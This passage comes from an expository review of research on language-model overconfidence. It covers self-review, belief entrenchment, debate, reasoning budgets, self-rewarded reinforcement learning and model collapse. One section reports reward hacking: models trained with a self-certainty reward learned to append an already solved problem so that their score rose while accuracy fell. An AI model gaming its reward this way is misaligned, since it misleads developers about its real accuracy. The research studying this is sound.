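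But part of that improvement is just pessimism. Asking GPT to look for bugs lowered its estimates by 12 points on failed patches and 11 on successful ones, so a simple numerical correction could have done the same. Estimates fell more on failed patches than on successful ones for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8). This suggests that their reviewers found real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

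The agents sometimes became less confident as they worked. Claude's average confidence estimate fell from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three quarters. The drop was similar on tasks that later succeeded and tasks that later failed, so it was hardly more informative than confidence in the finished patch.

Agreement between the models was also misleading. Before starting, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In the bug-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those. The reviews differed from the earlier predictions in both timing and instructions, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from asking for bugs.

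Favouritism doesn't explain the overconfidence either. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. This result is compatible with the bias towards a model's own text, because the patches themselves differed here, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only who appeared to have written the answer.

All three models date from late 2025, and newer ones solve more programming tasks. A higher success rate narrows the gap between a model's estimated and actual success rates even if the model is no better at reviewing its work, so a smaller gap in a newer model wouldn't prove that its self-judgement had improved. A clearly higher AUROC would be better evidence.

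### Whether reasoning drifts towards the first opinion

In questions about the future or about values, there may be no finished product to inspect and no answer key to consult. He and colleagues looked for a sign of biased reasoning that doesn't require one. By the martingale property, nobody should be able to predict from a reasoner's present belief which way its next thoughts will move it. The team tested this with a regression:

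$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \epsilon$$

Here $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the probability the model assigns to a claim before reasoning, and $\Delta b$ is the change in that probability afterwards. The Martingale Score is the estimated slope, $\beta_1$, which should be close to zero for an ideal Bayesian. A score of 0.1 means that a claim the model initially gives 80% probability gains 6 percentage points relative to one it initially gives 20%. He et al. call a positive score belief entrenchment, because reasoning strengthens whatever view the model already held.

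The study tested six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions about which papers to accept at a machine-learning conference. The models received either no special instructions, a request to think critically, or a request to stick to their first view. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the text and estimated the belief it expressed.

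With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question type and instruction had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit debates. Asking the models to think critically made little difference overall. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long response.

An unbiased model can also get a positive score by correcting initial underconfidence. Suppose events the model first puts at probability $b$ happen with frequency $0.5 + k(b-0.5)$, with $k$ above 1. If reasoning then moves the model to the correct probability on average, the expected change is $(k-1)(b-0.5)$, and the score is $k-1$. A forecasting score of 0.037 would require only a tiny initial error: events the model first rated at 80% would have to happen 81% of the time. If the same drift continued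 for ten steps, though, those events would have to happen 93% of the time, which would require a much larger initial error.

The way models write could have a similar effect. A response may present both sides first and state its conclusion later. The judge would then rate the belief as mild at the start and strong at the end, even if the model would have given the same answer throughout. Random errors by the judge are a less likely explanation because they push the score below zero. If the judge overestimates the first belief, the next change looks too low.

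The forecasting results give some reason to think the drift is harmful. Combinations with a score near zero ended with forecasts slightly better than a constant 50%, while those with a score of about 0.04 ended with forecasts worse than a constant 50%. A model that was only correcting its underconfidence should have ended with good forecasts. But the comparison ignores whether the score was positive or negative, and it includes models told to stick to their first view. He and colleagues could not show the same link for paper decisions, and the Reddit questions have no right answers to score against. A direct test would compare the accuracy of each model's first and last beliefs on the same questions. If the last beliefs were more accurate, the reasoning would have helped despite the positive score.

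### Two debaters and one winner

Debate might keep a model from drifting towards its first view. He et al. had two copies of a model argue opposite sides and found weaker evidence of drift. In forecasting, none of the 18 debate scores was statistically significant, and 12 were negative. Four of 18 were significantly positive for the Reddit questions, and 11 of 18 for paper decisions. Debate may have reduced the drift in forecasting, but its estimates were much less precise than those for step-by-step reasoning. For example, a debate score of −0.093 was not significant, while a step-by-step score of 0.012 was.

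Models that debate each other may become more certain of winning as the debate goes on. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hold 60 debates on policy questions. Each model privately stated its chance of winning after its opening, rebuttal and closing speeches. The average was 72.9% after the opening and 83.3% after the closing. Because only one side can win, it should have been 50% throughout. By the end, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance in 61.7% of the debates.

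This test reveals overconfidence without anyone having to decide who won, because well-calibrated debaters would average 50% over many debates, whatever each side has seen. The two sides had slightly different information, since each model stated its chances before it saw its opponent's latest speech, but this difference doesn't explain the result.

One side might have thought it was the stronger model, so the team also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence rose less, from 50.0% to 57.1%, and no debate ended with both sides above 75%.

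People are overconfident about debates too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The debaters' estimates varied far more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8. In this setting, the reasoning models were no better calibrated than the chat models. The models are now old, and the instruction to argue for one side may have affected their private estimates. They were also estimating their chances of winning, which is different from confidence that a claim is true. But when both sides become more confident, the increase can't reflect what the models learned from the arguments, because an argument that helps one side must hurt the other.

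### Whether thinking longer helps

If reasoning corrects mistakes, more of it might be expected to improve calibration. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) defines the overconfidence gap for a reasoning budget $B$, the maximum number of tokens a model may spend thinking before it answers:

$$\mathrm{OG}(B) = \mathrm{Conf}(B) - \mathrm{Acc}(B)$$

$\mathrm{Conf}$ is average confidence and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is accuracy. More thinking widens the gap between them if it raises confidence faster than accuracy, or if it lowers accuracy while confidence stays the same.

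*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that reasoning improves calibration. It compares six open reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with similar models that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The printed results for two of them, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every test, which may be a copying error, so six of the comparisons could be wrong. The pattern is still clear in the other models. On trivia, R1-Distill-Qwen was about as accurate as its counterpart Qwen2.5 (72.7% against 71.8%), but its expected calibration error was 0.042 instead of 0.129, so its better calibration was not just a result of getting more answers right.

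Yoon and colleagues also tested which parts of the reasoning improved calibration. They interrupted the models at regular intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they went on, while the non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement. The team then edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen and found that considering other answers improved calibration much more than reflecting on how confident to be. Removing the places where the model considered other answers or backtracked raised its calibration error (ECE) on trivia from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning at all (0.150), although accuracy did not fall. Removing the passage in which it assessed its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063.

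Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, came to the opposite conclusion. They took statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where scientists label their confidence as low, medium, high or very high, and asked models to guess the label. When they varied the reasoning budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, its overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a similar test about causes of cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

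Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The test had only 300 statements, so the initial gain could be due to chance. More importantly, the experiment compared a model's guess about the scientists' confidence with their actual confidence. This doesn't measure the confidence gap, because a model could overrate how certain climate scientists are while being suitably unsure of its own guess.

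Another difference is that Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that reason with models that don't, while Lacombe and colleagues gave one model more or less room to reason. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of a model's reasoning to make it continue, calibration did not reliably improve further. Both sets of results are compatible with the view that some reasoning helps on many questions and that extra length adds little or does harm. So is a result in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), where GPT-5 was better calibrated with about 1,000 tokens of reasoning than with none, both in its stated percentages and in its hedging phrases.

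Some new models reason by running text through the same internal layers several times instead of writing more. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, measured calibration after each pass. In two small Ouro reasoning models, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.13–0.14 after the first pass to 0.18–0.21 after the sixth. Their developers had trained them for only four passes, and the team measured how well the models predicted the next token of a problem's text rather than how well they solved it. The result still shows that repeated processing can make a model's confidence less accurate even when that processing doesn't include the model's own written arguments.

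*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested how thinking time affects stronger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are about a year older than the leading systems of late 2026. The models had to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of people in a country with high blood pressure, and give a range for each that had a 95% chance of containing the true value. Across all models and settings, the ranges contained it only 9% to 44% of the time.

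Nine of the models could reason with low, medium or high effort. More effort made their ranges wider relative to the estimates, but the ranges did not contain the true value significantly more often. Accuracy improved for some models. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% with low effort to 39% with medium and 37% with high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. The effort levels aren't fully comparable, because some models left more questions unanswered with low effort. In 89% of cases, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its allowance before answering. The choice of model mattered more than the effort setting. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

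## Training a model to agree with itself

Voting and reflection leave a model's weights unchanged, so their effects end with the answer. Training on the same signals changes the weights, so the effects persist and spread to other questions. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a rule gives each answer a number called a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics, the reward is usually 1 if the answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't.

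An intrinsic reward scores a model by its confidence or by how much its answers agree with each other, without an answer key. Developers can then train on questions nobody has answered, but the model can also increase its reward without becoming more accurate.

### Agreement and certainty as rewards

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards agreement. The model answers a question several times, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. A response $y$ to question $x$ then earns

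$$r_{\text{TTRL}}(x,y) = \mathbb{1}\big[\text{answer}(y) = \text{majority answer}\big]$$

The name comes from the fact that developers can run it on the very questions they want answered.

Intuitor, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed, rewards certainty. At each token it measures how far the model's probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary $V$, and it averages the result over the response's $|y|$ tokens:

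$$r_{\text{Intuitor}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{v\in V}\ln\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. This quantity, called self-certainty, is zero when every token is equally likely. It has no upper limit, because pushing unlikely tokens ever closer to zero keeps raising it. Entropy minimisation has a similar aim but uses the average entropy $H$ of the model's predictions, so its reward can't go above zero:

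$$r_{\text{entropy}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(p_t)$$

Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called GRPO, which compares responses to the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If five of eight responses give the majority answer, those five score +0.77 and the other three score −1.29. If all eight give the same answer, every score is zero, and the agreement reward for that question no longer changes the model's weights.

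### The arithmetic of a majority reward

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what a majority reward does to a model's favourite answer. (They are a different team from the one behind the Martingale Score.) Suppose the favourite has probability $p$, and the model gives enough answers for the vote to pick it every time. Training often includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The reward treats all responses with the favourite answer alike, so only their total probability changes. The best new value $p'$ is the one that maximises

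$$p' - \beta\left[p'\ln\frac{p'}{p} + (1-p')\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}\right]$$

The first term is the expected reward and the bracket is the KL divergence. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round of training multiplies the odds of the model's favourite answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not that answer is right. If $\beta = 1$ and each round uses the latest model as its reference, a favourite that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83%, 93% and 97% over four rounds. If the favourite is wrong and the right answer starts at 30%, the right answer falls to 18%, 8%, 3% and 1%. Each round counts the same evidence again, because it multiplies the favourite's odds by 2.7 when no new evidence has arrived.

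If the penalty always used the original model as its reference, the best value would stay at 64% however long training went on. But developers use very small penalties or none, and the default runs in this study had none. In a trial with $\beta = 0.005$, the factor in the formula is $e^{200}$, which allows near-certainty even with a fixed reference. Adding that penalty delayed the model's eventual collapse by only about 40 steps.

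A real training step moves the model only part of the way to $p'$. He et al. checked this on four problems, with 1,024 responses in each vote. On one problem, the most common answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth and 99.8% at the fiftieth. The most common answer stayed the same on all four problems. Ordinary runs use far fewer responses, often eight, so the most common answer can change between steps when two answers have similar shares.

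This theory treats each question separately. If questions didn't affect each other, training would make the model's most common answer to each question its only answer. Accuracy would rise to that of a majority vote and stay there. In real runs, accuracy can rise above that level or fall below it.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on about 17,000 mathematics competition problems and tested it on three other competitions. At first, training on majority votes matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell.

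The team then tried to prevent the fall by varying the sampling temperature, the number of responses per question, the amount of data in each update and the KL penalty for five intrinsic rewards. The model eventually got worse under nearly every setting. The main exception was self-certainty, with which the model neither collapsed nor improved much when they changed the number of responses. When they combined the most stable settings for the majority reward, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

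The collapse came sooner with larger votes. It came within 180 steps with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer did not collapse during the first pass. A larger vote pushes the model more strongly towards the answer it already gives most often.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had found the same rise and fall in a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 responses per vote. On two sets of training problems, the model's best accuracy was about the same as when it was trained on true answers. On the 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

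That behaviour explains how accuracy can fall below the level of a majority vote. The model uses the same weights for every question, so it can learn to give one fixed answer to everything, which gets the full agreement reward each time. This destroys answers that were already right, whereas reinforcing the model's most common answer to each question would not. Shafayat and colleagues point out that developers can keep the peak accuracy by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers as an outside check.

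Shared weights can also raise a model's accuracy above that of its own majority vote. He and colleagues also ran TTRL on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Before training, a majority vote over 1,024 responses was right 37.3% of the time for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 50.8% for the 7B version. After training, single responses were right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time. This is the best evidence that a majority reward can do more than train a model to give the answers its vote already favored. But 30 problems is a small test, and other researchers suspect that Qwen models had already seen some public mathematics problems, which would make it easier for training to bring out answers they had seen before.

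### What happens on individual problems

To see whether training corrects mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, for 100 rounds each. They based the reward on certainty, measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, instead of on a vote. On 22 problems, the model only became more certain of its first preference, right or wrong. It switched from a wrong answer to a right one on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome depended on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

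Training on one problem could still help with another. The team took six problems on which the highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong and trained on each alone. The model became more certain of its mistakes on the problems it was trained on, but its answers to two problems outside the training went from wrong to right. The model had also corrected its answers to those two in the first experiment, so they were probably easy to change.

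Whether training collapsed depended on the number of problems. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. In repeated runs, training on 32 problems never led to collapse and training on 512 always did. He and colleagues think that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour. In support, they found that the 512-problem run had moved about twice as far from the original model as the 32-problem run. GRPO may also help explain the stability, because groups of unanimous answers have no effect on the weights. The model soon agreed with itself almost completely on the 32 problems, so training had nearly stopped.

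Small training sets are natural in test-time training, where a developer adapts the model to one set of questions. In a run on 40 competition problems, performance improved and then stayed level. But a stable model can still be wrong. The team also trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps every vote was wrong, yet accuracy on two other competitions had gone up, so the model must have learned something useful other than the answers.

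He and colleagues also use the collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They record the step at which fewer than 1% of the intrinsic rewards match the rewards that an answer key would give. In the fastest version of the test, seven models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. Models that lasted longer gained more from training on true answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training and predicted the gains better than counting how many problems a model could solve at least once in 256 tries. It does require an answer key, because it compares the intrinsic rewards with the true ones, although the team lists it as a method that needs none.

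None of the models in the study has more than 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, but the Qwen3 models lasted longer than their older Qwen2.5 counterparts. Since the strongest systems of late 2026 are both larger and newer than the models tested, the results don't clearly predict how those systems would behave.

### How certainty rewards go wrong

The five rewards failed in three ways. Training on majority votes or self-certainty led to a gradual decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the model write too little, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. Ten tokens at 90% each give 35%, while a hundred give less than 0.003%. The two rewards that average certainty over tokens led the model to fill its responses with repetition. If a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats,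 adding 400 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each lowers the average to 0.11, although the model is no surer of its answer.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, found a faster decline when they trained three Qwen base models with certainty rewards. Accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually to below its starting level. The models also used words such as "but" and "wait" less often. These words often mark where a model turns to another possibility, and they tend to have high entropy, so a reward for low entropy discourages them. Yoon and colleagues found that a reasoning model's calibration improved because it considered other answers, so this training may damage calibration as well as accuracy.

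The most extreme divergence between self-certainty and accuracy comes from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (October 2026). Lu, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor's reward on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on the MATH test questions fell from 73.43% to zero. A small Llama model also ended with zero accuracy and higher self-certainty than it started with.

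In one of the paper's examples, the model has to add up all the divisors of 284 that are smaller than 284, then do the same with the total. At its best point in training, the model answered correctly with a self-certainty of 93.74. At the end of training, it computed that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 out of its list of divisors. It checked the incomplete list several times and gave a wrong answer, with a higher self-certainty of 101.60.

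Intuitor's reward does not usually make accuracy collapse to zero. In another comparison in the same paper, accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%, and He and colleagues found that self-certainty was one of the slowest rewards to degrade. Zhao and colleagues reported stable training as long as the current model computed the reward. When they used a frozen copy of the original model instead, the trained model learned after about 100 steps to add an already solved problem to its answers, which inflated the score and ruined accuracy. They concluded that updating the model that computes the reward prevents this kind of reward hacking, but the later collapse shows that updating it is not always enough.

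Lu and colleagues were also testing a rival method of their own, so they had a reason to look for cases where Intuitor fails. Their method rewards a response only if the model is more certain of it than of most others at many levels, from the most certain tokens to the least certain. In their comparison, the method's accuracy peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7%. This shows that a closed loop can be made more stable, but the main training runs lasted only 115 steps, while the most stable majority-vote run survived about 1,000.

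Training a model on its own certainty does not always make its confidence less informative. Zhao and colleagues found that Intuitor raised a model's confidence overall, but that this confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones more clearly than it did after training on true answers.

Rewards for agreement also don't depend on how the model reached its answer. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang et al., 2025) found that responses with widely shared answers often contained wrong reasoning, even when the answer was right. In one example, a model answering a multiple-choice question about the temperature of frozen water picks 0°C because it wrongly believes that all the other options, including 32°C, are boiling points. The answer wins the vote, so training reinforces the false belief as well, and the model may later claim that water boils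 at 32°C.

### Whether the early gains are new ability

The models do score higher on new questions early in training, but some of this gain comes from learning to answer in the expected form. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-1.5B school mathematics problems in a chat format, it produced repetitive nonsense and got 0.2% right. After training with Intuitor it got 71.1% right, close to the 74.7% it reached when trained with true answers. The model can't have learned school mathematics from its own certainty in so short a time. The same training raised accuracy only from 29.7% to 31.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge that the team ran in the test's original format.

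Zhang and colleagues similarly concluded that most of the early improvement in their models came from following instructions better, and that reasoning improved only a little. Models that had already been instruction-tuned gained almost nothing. One specialised model, Qwen2.5-Math, kept improving throughout, so the short rise and early fall do not occur in every model.

The finding that intrinsic rewards do as well as true answers is easy to misread. Lu and colleagues trained three models on the same MATH problems and averaged their accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests. The table gives each model's highest average during training with each of the two intrinsic rewards and with true answers.

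| Model | Before training | Intuitor | TTRL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 27.6% |

Training on true answers beat TTRL by about half a point at most. The model's votes may be nearly as informative as an answer key. Alternatively, the key may have added very little in such short training, and most of the gain may have come from changes that almost any sensible reward would produce. The second explanation better fits the result for the Llama model, which had already been instruction-tuned and gained little even with true answers.

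In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. The same rewards often did not improve Llama and OLMo models. The researchers think the training brought out useful habits the Qwen model already had, such as working through problems in code.

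Many experiments with intrinsic rewards use Qwen models, so a gain in a Qwen model is weak evidence that the reward carried information about correctness. A fair test would compare the intrinsic reward with a random one on the same model. Zhao and colleagues did this in their own set-up and found that random rewards led to collapse, while self-certainty gave steady gains. They also report gains in Llama and OLMo models and in Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. Some gains therefore can't be explained by the choice of Qwen models or reproduced with random rewards.

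### Exploration and the wrong majority

Developers can try to stop training from removing every answer except the favourite by adding a reward or penalty that preserves the others. Researchers call any such reward or penalty "exploration". In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) calculated how strong it has to be.

Their simplest model has one question with $n$ possible answers. Each answer earns a reward equal to the chance that another response agrees with it, and exploration pulls the probabilities towards equality with strength $c$. If the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

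$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

A balance is stable if $M$ is above one half and unstable if $M$ is below one half, where any small change grows. The right-hand side is largest at $M = 1/2$, where it equals $n/(4(n-1))$, so no leader can persist if $c$ is above that value. Equal probabilities are stable only if $c$ is above $1/n$.

For ten answers, these boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. Below 0.10, one answer comes to dominate, and at $c = 0.05$ it ends up with 95% of the probability. Above 0.28, the model loses its preference and all ten answers go to 10%. Between the boundaries, the result depends on the starting point. At $c = 0.2$, a leading answer that starts above 24% rises to 76%, while one that starts lower falls back to 10%. Preventing a collapse therefore takes less exploration early in training than later. The boundaries also depend on the reward. For TTRL's majority reward, with ten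 answers and 16 responses, they are 0.36 and 0.77.

Exploration of this kind can keep the right answer among the samples, but it can't make that answer overtake a more probable wrong one if the training rule treats all answers alike. Suppose the wrong answer A starts out more probable than the right answer B. Before B could overtake A, the two would have to become equally probable. From then on, the rule would change both probabilities by the same amount, so they would stay equal. The proof assumes that probabilities change smoothly and that only one question is involved.

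Hwang and Hwang also studied a bonus for rare answers, which gives each response an extra reward of $-c\ln(N/G)$ when $N$ of the $G$ responses share its answer. Take a group that has almost collapsed, with $G-1$ responses giving the favourite and one giving another answer. The lone response earns a bonus of $c\ln G$. Each of the others earns 1 for matching the majority and a small bonus of $c\ln\frac{G}{G-1}$. The lone response comes out ahead if

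$$c > \frac{1}{\ln(G-1)}$$

which is 0.51 for groups of eight. This holds if the developer adds the bonus before GRPO rescales the rewards. Added afterwards, it has to be two to three times as large.

They tested the bonus by running TTRL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer on 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess. With a bonus of 0.6, added before the rescaling, it had collapsed on less than 2%. The chance that 32 responses included at least one correct answer was 71.0% with the bonus and 56.1% without it.

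But the bonus also lowered accuracy. A single response was right 36.5% of the time after training with the bonus and 48.1% without it, compared with 35.4% before training. Plain TTRL gets more single responses right by training the model to give its most common answer more often, but where that answer is wrong, the model drops right answers it used to give.

In a separate multiple-choice experiment, the model sometimes switched to a different letter on questions that had already collapsed. The single-question theory rules this out, but training on one question changes the weights the model uses for all the others. Such a switch can correct a wrong favourite, but the reward doesn't make corrections more likely than new mistakes. Reliably correcting wrong favourites requires a signal that depends on whether the answer is right, such as one from a verifier.

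A verifier or a selecting model can only choose a right answer if one is still among the samples. Hwang and Hwang had a separate model pick the best of 32 responses to each of the 128 problems. It picked a right answer 60.3% of the time when the responses came from the untrained model, 52.6% after plain TTRL, and 56.9% after TTRL with the bonus.

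## Repeated training on a model's own outputs

The rewards in the previous section push a model towards answers it already prefers. A simpler loop uses no reward. A model writes text, its successor learns to imitate that text, and the process repeats. Developers do this deliberately to get cheap training data, and accidentally when they collect training text from a web that already contains model output. The main worry is model collapse, in which successive versions lose variety, rare content and finally quality. Collapse and overconfidence often both result from probability shifting onto outputs the model already favours, but a loop can produce one without the other.

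### A bell curve that copies itself

A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, is simple enough to show the problem exactly, because it has only a mean and a variance. Suppose a researcher takes $n = 100$ measurements from a population with variance $\sigma^2$ and fits a curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

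The researcher then draws 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, discards the old ones, fits a new curve and repeats. The variance estimate is slightly too low on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The expected value is $(1-1/n)\sigma^2$, so after $t$ rounds

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma_t^2] = 0.99^{\,t}\,\sigma^2$$

The expected variance shrinks by 1% a round, to about 37% of the original after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500.

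Each round also shifts the mean by a small random amount, and nothing corrects the shift. After $t$ rounds, the mean's expected squared error is $(1-0.99^{\,t})\sigma^2$, exactly the variance the curve has lost. After 100 rounds, the curve is much narrower than the population, and its centre is off by about 0.8 population standard deviations (root mean square). Anyone who used it to make forecasts would give ranges that were too narrow and in the wrong place.

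Most runs also lose more variance than the average does, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. After 100 rounds, the median run has about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ keeps the average variance from shrinking, but the median run still falls to about 36%. This happens because the variance changes by a random factor each round, and rises and falls of the same percentage don't cancel. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting variance.

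Rare content can disappear faster. If one text in 1,000 mentions a subject, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. If the sample does miss it, a successor that copied the sample's frequencies exactly would give the subject zero probability, and no later version could bring it back. Language models generalise and never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so they lose rare content more gradually.

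### The experiment that made collapse famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that with the $n-1$ formula the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. They distinguished early collapse, in which a model loses rare content, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

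They also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into passages of 64 tokens, and had the model continue each passage for another 64. The continuations became the training data for the next version. They ran the experiment five times and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

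Models trained without any of the original data lost some performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, although the same paper reports a perplexity of 34 for the starting model. When each round of training included a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. Successive models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about the builders of medieval churches led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

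The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The model was tiny, and few developers would throw away their real data after every round.

### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that data on the web accumulate instead of being replaced. In the bell-curve example, accumulation means adding each new batch of 100 numbers to a growing pool and fitting the curve to all of it. The batch from round $k$ makes up only $1/k$ of the pool when it arrives, so its random error moves the mean only $1/k$ as far and adds only $1/k^2$ as much squared error. These contributions have a finite sum:

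$$1+\frac14+\frac19+\frac1{16}+\dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.645$$

The squared error of the mean therefore never exceeds 1.645 times its value after the first round. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, quote an exact limit for the variance from earlier work by Joshua Kazdan and colleagues. The limit is $\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)/(\pi/\sqrt n)$ times the original variance, or 98.4% of it for batches of 100.

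| Rounds | Expected variance left, replacing data | Expected variance left, accumulating data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same kind of bound for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ inputs. With $T$ examples per round and noise of variance $s^2$, the error on new data after $n$ rounds is

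$$\frac{s^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n \;\;\text{(replacing)}, \qquad \frac{s^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\;\text{(accumulating)}$$

After 100 rounds, replacing the data multiplies the original error by 100, while accumulating multiplies it by 1.63.

They then trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. Test error rose round after round when new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when new stories were added to the old ones. Error still rose, though more slowly, when the team used equally large sets with none of the original stories, so the larger amount of data doesn't fully explain the benefit of accumulation. For a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the damage.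 The pictures still varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

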